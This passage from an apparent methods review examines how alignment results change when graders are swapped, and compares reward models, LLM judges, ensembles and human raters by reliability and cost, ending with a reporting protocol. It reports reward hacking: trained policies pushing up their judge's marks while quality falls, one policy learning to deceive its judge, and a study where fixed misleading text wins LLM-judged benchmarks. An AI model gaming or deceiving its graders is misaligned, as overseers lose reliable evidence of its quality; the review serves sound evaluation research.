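Other researchers have changed the grader less completely. In the table, a change of level means the scores or the gaps between systems changed, a change of order means the ranking changed, and a change of shape means different weightings came out best. The last row is the largest rescoring of stored outputs among these examples, though it isn't a Pareto front.

| Study | Original and new graders | Level | Order | Shape |
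|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, BeaverTails | GPT-2 pair; two held-out scorers | Rewards-in-Context well inside the others | MAESTRO stays first | No change reported |
| Lee and colleagues, HH-RLHF | GPT-2 pair; two held-out scorers | Rewards-in-Context well inside the others | MAESTRO stays first | Harmless half worse on both goals |
| Li and colleagues, three goals | Three public scorers; GPT-4 | Different units | Reported as closely matching | Not tested |
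| *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment*, mathematics | Qwen; GPT-4o | Smaller gain in percentage points | Aligned model stays ahead | Not tested |
| Rame and colleagues, image captions | BLEU and ROUGE; other caption metrics | Different units | Blends beat both specialised copies | Best results move towards the middle |
| Pozzobon and colleagues, toxicity | Older and newer Perspective | Changed for 13 of 37 models | 24 of 37 changed rank | Not a front |

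The clearest change in a front's shape comes from Rame and colleagues' captioning test, where the change favored blended models. They trained one copy of a captioning model on BLEU and another on ROUGE, then blended the two in different proportions. On the training metrics, each copy did best on its own metric and the blends fell in between. On metrics that neither copy had trained on, blends did better than both copies. For BLEU2, which is closely related to the BLEU metric used in training, the best blend was mostly the BLEU copy. Blends probably did better because each copy had picked up quirks of its own metric and blending diluted them.

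A similar pattern appeared in image generation with two public models of visual taste, *ava* and *cafe*. Training an image generator on *ava* also raised its *cafe* scores, but training on *cafe* led to poor *ava* scores. Blends with 10% or 20% of the *cafe*-trained generator scored higher on *ava* than the *ava*-trained generator alone, so there was no trade-off in that range.

Li and colleagues checked HoE with GPT-4 on two sets of prompts that no method had trained on. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with the original ones for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and Li and colleagues averaged the three win rates. They report that the results align closely with those from the public scorers, the GPT-2 pair and the humour classifier. This is useful evidence that HoE's high scores weren't just a product of those scorers, particularly because GPT-4 is a very different kind of grader.

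But an average over three goals can't confirm a Pareto front, because a method that wins 90%, 60% and 30% of comparisons on the three goals has the same average as one that wins 60% on each. The average also hides HoE's weakest result. On HelpSteer2 prompts, HoE scored 2.36 when asked only for helpfulness and 1.50 when asked only for harmlessness, far above every other method. When asked for both, it scored 0.66 and came sixth of seven, ahead of only the unmodified model. The two public scorers conflict most in that setting, so a second evaluation would have been most informative there.

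Li and colleagues give the accuracy of the GPT-2 helpful and harmless models as "nearly 0.8", which is higher than the model cards' figures of about 0.73. For humour, they cite an F1 score of 0.95 on a dataset of jokes (F1 penalises both missed jokes and false alarms). Recognising a joke in such a dataset is much easier than judging whether an assistant's reply is funny, so the score is weak evidence that the humour axis measures how funny replies are.

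A smaller percentage-point gain can reflect a higher starting point rather than a weaker result, as the mathematics test in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment* shows. In the main experiment, the share of solutions rated as engaging rose from 50.1% to 87.3%, a gain of 37 percentage points. In GPT-4o's check, the gain was 13 points, but GPT-4o rated 84.2% of the original model's solutions as engaging, which left less room for improvement. Measured as odds (the number of engaging solutions for each unengaging one), the gains are similar, at about sevenfold in the main experiment and almost sixfold with GPT-4o. This comparison is approximate because the two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same version of the model.

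The other axis in that experiment was the share of correct answers, which doesn't depend on the judge's preferences. Guiding the original model towards correct answers during decoding raised accuracy from 68.5% to 79.9% and lowered engagement from 51.3% to 45.5%. Guiding it towards engagement raised engagement to 71.9% and accuracy slightly, to 70.1%. A biased judge could have exaggerated the changes in engagement, but not the 11-point gain in accuracy.

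## What larger scorers, language-model judges and people add

The evaluator swaps in the previous section mostly replaced one small public scorer with another. For stronger evidence, a researcher can use a larger reward model, train a separate one, prompt a general language model, combine several graders or pay human graders. Each option removes some of a small scorer's errors but has its own weaknesses.

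### Larger reward models

Gao and colleagues found that a larger scorer usually tolerates more optimisation before quality falls, but a small scorer built for one task can still grade that task better than a larger model. Gehrmann compared CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter translation metric from 2022, with GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter Aya Expanse on difficult pairs of translations. On translations into Chinese, CometKiwi picked the better one 86% of the time, against 80% and 79% for the larger models. It roughly matched the better of the two on translations into German and did much worse on translations into English.

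Noisy labels also limit how much a larger scorer can help. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, a new reward model trained on 90% of HH-RLHF ranked 70.2% of the remaining pairs correctly. The model cards for the two GPT-2 models report about 73%, although each model had to learn only one half of the dataset.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger scorers are harder to exploit during training. (They are a different team from the Liu and colleagues who tested ten scorers in 2024.) Their "gold" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that marked responses from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its marks directly, much as a reward model would, then trained three policies against these smaller judges. Most policies eventually got the maximum mark from their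 own judge, while their marks from the gold judge fell. With larger judges, the gold marks peaked higher and fell later, but neither the largest judge nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

A large scorer that only grades finished responses is less likely to be exploited, because no policy has been trained to maximize its scores, though it may still share the training scorer's errors.

### A separately trained oracle

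On four of its six datasets, *Alignment-Aware Decoding* separates grading from selection by giving the oracle, the reward model that grades responses, ten times as much preference data as the policy. The researchers used the smaller sample to train both the policy, with DPO, and a "picker", a second reward model that chooses between two responses in the best-of-2 baseline.

At each step, the new decoding method considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the DPO policy's most likely token. Among these, it chooses the one whose probability DPO training raised most. It doesn't use the picker. The oracle then grades the finished responses from every method.

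The oracle was more accurate than the picker on all four datasets. On UltraFeedback, it ranked 76.2% of test pairs correctly, compared with 69.5% for the picker. But the oracle's training data included every pair used to train the picker, so their errors are probably correlated.

In the earlier example of choosing among 16 equally good responses, if the picker's errors have a correlation of c with the oracle's, the oracle's scores will show an average gain of 1.77c standard deviations. At c = 0.5, that is a gain of 0.88 standard deviations, even though the chosen responses are no better than the rest. Training the two models on separate halves of the data would stop them from learning the same mislabelled pairs, but they would still learn the same annotators' habits. Removing that dependence requires labels from different people, preferably following different instructions.

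For the other two datasets, Skywork and Nectar, the researchers used public reward models as oracles and also had GPT-4 compare the responses. On Nectar, the reward model and GPT-4 gave very different results for the Qwen policies. The table shows how often the new method beat each rival, including EFT, another decoding method that uses the policies from before and after DPO.

| Rival | Qwen 0.6B, Starling | Qwen 0.6B, GPT-4 | Qwen 4B, Starling | Qwen 4B, GPT-4 |
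|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before DPO | 93% | 52% | 94% | 61% |
| Policy after DPO | 84% | 44% | 85% | 54% |
| Best-of-2 | 70% | 48% | 74% | 50% |
| EFT | 58% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Starling scored the new decoding method above all four rivals. Under GPT-4's grading, the method lost to three of them with the smaller policy and tied with two with the larger one. Starling was trained on GPT-4's rankings, so different grading preferences are an unlikely explanation. More probably, the method found responses that Starling overrates, although the GPT-4 version and instructions used for grading may also have differed from those used for the rankings. With Llama policies, the method won under both graders, and on Skywork the oracle and GPT-4 broadly agreed.

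### Language-model judges

An LLM judge can apply a written criterion, such as whether a refusal was necessary, but a scorer with one fixed output can't. Researchers can also build safeguards into the judging. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a study of LLM judges' failures, describes how the Arena-Hard benchmark does this. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares a model's answer with a baseline on a five-point scale. It sees each pair in both orders to offset any preference for a position, which gives 1,000 judgements per model.

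These safeguards don't protect against someone determined to find weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) that a "model" can win most comparisons on popular LLM-judged benchmarks by returning the same irrelevant text, designed to mislead the judge, to every prompt.

Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training can lead to the same kind of failure. They trained a second group of judges to write out their reasoning before giving a mark. Most of these judges learned from examples of the gold judge's reasoning. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and what happened to the policies trained against that judge.

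| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' marks from gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Fell late in training |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's grading criteria | 0.90 | Fell late in training |
| 8B, reasoning, no examples from the gold judge | 0.86 | Fell late in training |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 0.89 | Kept rising |

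One of the policies in the last two rows had learned to deceive the judge instead of answering better, even though the high scores in both rows came from held-out prompts and a much larger judge. The researchers discovered this by reading the policy's responses, and they saw the pattern consistently in the more than 100 examples they inspected. They had already written rules against such tricks into the judge's instructions, and several further revisions didn't help.

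Changing the judge didn't expose the problem either. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It did much worse on the benchmark's hard prompts, scoring 39.1%, and policies built on Qwen models didn't reach the same level. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses.

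The table also suggests that the training judge's origin matters more than its measured agreement. Policies learned to fool the gold judge only when their training judge had copied the gold judge's reasoning. An oracle that shares training data with the picker could be vulnerable for a similar reason.

Companies also retire the commercial models used as judges. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for three GPT-4 models, including GPT-4 Turbo. After a shutdown, OpenAI no longer accepts requests for the model through its standard service. A judge with open weights avoids this problem, although its scores may still vary between runs if its reasoning is sampled randomly.

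### Ensembles

Three judges that are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors, are right 84% of the time by majority vote. If each is still right 75% of the time but all three are wrong on the same 15% of responses, and their other errors are independent, the majority is right only 82% of the time. Adding more judges that share those errors cannot raise this above 85%.

Real judges can share far more than that. Gehrmann asked several language models whether an article supported its summary. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time. Every language model matched the human labels on 70% to 74% of summaries. Two judges with about 72% accuracy and independent errors would agree only 60% of the time. At 89% agreement, the two models shared about four in five of their errors. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels, since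 human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Even so, a vote between these two models would add little.

Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, used two panels to compare five ways of correcting a model's responses. One panel had three LLM judges with 70 billion or more parameters, and the other had three highly ranked reward models. The researchers report agreement as Fleiss' kappa:

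κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Across 90 combinations of base model, method and benchmark, kappa ranged from −0.01 to 0.48 for the LLM judges and from 0.08 to 0.42 for the reward models.

Those figures exaggerate the disagreement in some cases. If every judge picks the corrected response 98% of the time, they will agree 96% of the time by chance, so 97% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.23. At a win rate of 50%, 62% agreement would give about the same kappa. In one combination, the majority of LLM judges chose the corrected response every time, yet kappa was −0.01. Azmat and colleagues conclude that judges agree more often when a response that needed correcting still contains harm, but the kappa formula could produce much of that pattern by itself.

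The disagreement was real where the win rate was closer to even. For one method, the LLM judges' average kappa on a safety benchmark was 0.44 with a win rate of 61%, which implies that two judges agreed about 73% of the time on average.

Both panels ranked the same method first on average but ranked the others differently. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the instruction-tuned Llama model came second with the LLM judges, at 95.2%, and fourth with the reward models, at 75.3%. The LLM judges judged which response was free of harm, whereas the reward models rated responses more generally, so both rankings could be accurate.

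More elaborate schemes have judges debate, or use another model to check the judges' reasoning. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) reports gains from several of these schemes but lists cost, sensitivity to wording and shared biases as remaining problems.

### People

Human raters can notice that a response is useless even when every model in a panel scores it highly. In a study in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, 40 people made 502 comparisons between responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy. They confirmed the main result, preferring the new method to each rival in 59–74% of comparisons. But best-of-2, which the oracle had ranked third of five, came last with the human raters.

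The ratings imply that people would choose the plain DPO policy's response over best-of-2's about 65% of the time, although the oracle scored best-of-2 higher. Best-of-2 is the only method in the study that used the picker, and both the picker and the oracle were trained on Skywork data. An error shared by the two models would explain the result, but with 502 judgements spread over five methods, chance could explain part of it.

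Results from an LLM-judged benchmark can't replace human votes. Critics claimed that training on data from Chatbot Arena could improve a model's performance there by 112%. Arena, which runs the site, replied that the experiment had used Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts with an LLM judge and no human labels.

Human raters disagree with each other and can believe mistakes that are stated confidently. Another team can't repeat a study with the same raters in the same conditions, but it can reanalyse the ratings if the researchers publish them with the responses and instructions.

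### The cost of grading 110,000 responses

A comparison of five methods at 11 weightings on 2,000 prompts produces 110,000 responses. If an LLM judge reads 600 tokens per response, including its instructions, and returns marks for both helpfulness and harmlessness in 20 tokens, the comparison takes 66 million input tokens and 2.2 million output tokens. If the judge reasons first, it produces about 1,000 output tokens per response, or 110 million in total. The most thorough judge that Liu and colleagues measured averaged 982 tokens per response.

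The table uses the half-price batch rates in Anthropic's *Pricing* from November 2026 and OpenAI's *Pricing* from September.

| Judge | Marks only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $4 | $31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $8 | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $77 | $616 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $154 | $1,232 |

GPT-4 Turbo, a typical judge in older papers, would have cost $363 for scores alone at September's prices. Pairwise grading costs more. Comparing a new method with each of four others, in both orders, takes 176,000 judgements, or about $150 with Sonnet 5.5 if each judgement uses 750 input tokens.

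The other estimates assume $2 per GPU hour and $20 per hour for raters. A GPT-2 scorer takes 50 milliseconds per response, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes 200. Each goal has its own scorer. Liu and colleagues needed about 80 GPU hours for one pass over 164,000 training examples, so training two oracles for two passes each would cost about $640, excluding grading.

| Evaluator | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves | Cost | Can others repeat the grading? |
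|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 pair, for comparison | – | Refusal bias, poor fact-checking | $6 | Yes, with the same weights |
| Two 8B reward models | Some misreadings by small models | Faults in the labels, formatting bias | $24 | Yes, with the same weights |
| Two separately trained oracles | Errors from too little data | Habits of shared annotators | $660 | Only if the authors release the weights |
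| LLM judge | Failure to apply a specific criterion | Style bias, deceptive text | $4 to $1,232 | Until the company withdraws the model |
| Three 8B reward models per goal | Part of the independent error | Shared errors | $73 | Yes, with the same weights |
| People, 500 comparisons with three raters each | Errors that a careful reader can see | Disagreement, persuasive mistakes | $1,000 | They can reanalyse the ratings |

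The human figure is based on two minutes per judgement. If one system wins 60% of 500 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points. Having one person rate all 110,000 responses, at a minute each, would cost about $37,000.

### When a small scorer is the right choice

At these prices, cost is no longer a good reason to grade with a small scorer alone, since the cheapest LLM judge costs about as much as the GPU time for the GPT-2 pair. Cost still matters in training, because the policy needs a score for every response it tries. Liu and colleagues ran the reasoning judge on 32 GPUs during training and the policy on another 32, and a full run took about 120 hours. At $2 per GPU hour, the judge alone would cost around $7,700 for one policy. A group with a single GPU could not run that experiment, but it could train against a GPT-2 scorer.

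Open weights let people repeat a measurement exactly, and many more people can do so in practice when the model is small. A student can check a GPT-2 score from 2024 on one machine, without an account or a company's permission.

The best scientific use of these scorers is to test an optimiser against a stated objective, as in the IMDb test of DPO. A paper could use the GPT-2 harmless model in the same way by defining its goal as a high score from that model.

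Such a test is evidence that a method optimises the given scores better. To conclude that the method also makes models more helpful and harmless, we would need evidence that the scores track those qualities in the responses it produces. For example, the deceptive policy that Liu and colleagues trained was excellent at raising the gold judge's marks, but its responses were of little use to people who wanted an answer.

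Many papers need only the first claim. MAESTRO's results support it well for the harmless–helpful task. The check with held-out scorers gives some support to the second claim. Labelling the axes "GPT-2 harmless score" and "GPT-2 helpful score" would make the difference clear.

### A reporting protocol

1. Name every scorer's exact version and input format, and say whether it trained the policy, labelled data, guided decoding or graded results. Perspective's scores changed without notice, and recent detoxification papers can report standard toxicity measures without making clear which classifier produced them.
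2. Score all methods' responses again with a held-out scorer whose labels come from different people, and publish the new numbers as well as the plot. The yogurt refusals looked harmless until Lee and colleagues changed the scorer.
3. Include innocent prompts that sound dangerous, and report refusal rates and response lengths. Scorers trained on harmlessness data alone almost always rate a refusal above a good answer.
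4. Read at least 100 of the highest-scoring responses and publish a random sample of them. Reading exposed the deceptive policy when two LLM judges had not.
5. Collect a few hundred blind human comparisons between the leading methods, including any that use a scorer to select responses. Best-of-2 fell from third to last when people did the rating.
6. Give the hypervolume's reference point, the weightings and the spread across training runs. Adding a poor third method can reverse the order of two others, and MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups on summaries was far smaller than the variation between runs.
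7. Release the responses with their raw scores and human ratings. With Perspective closing and several GPT-4 models gone, later researchers will need the original text to compare old methods with new ones.
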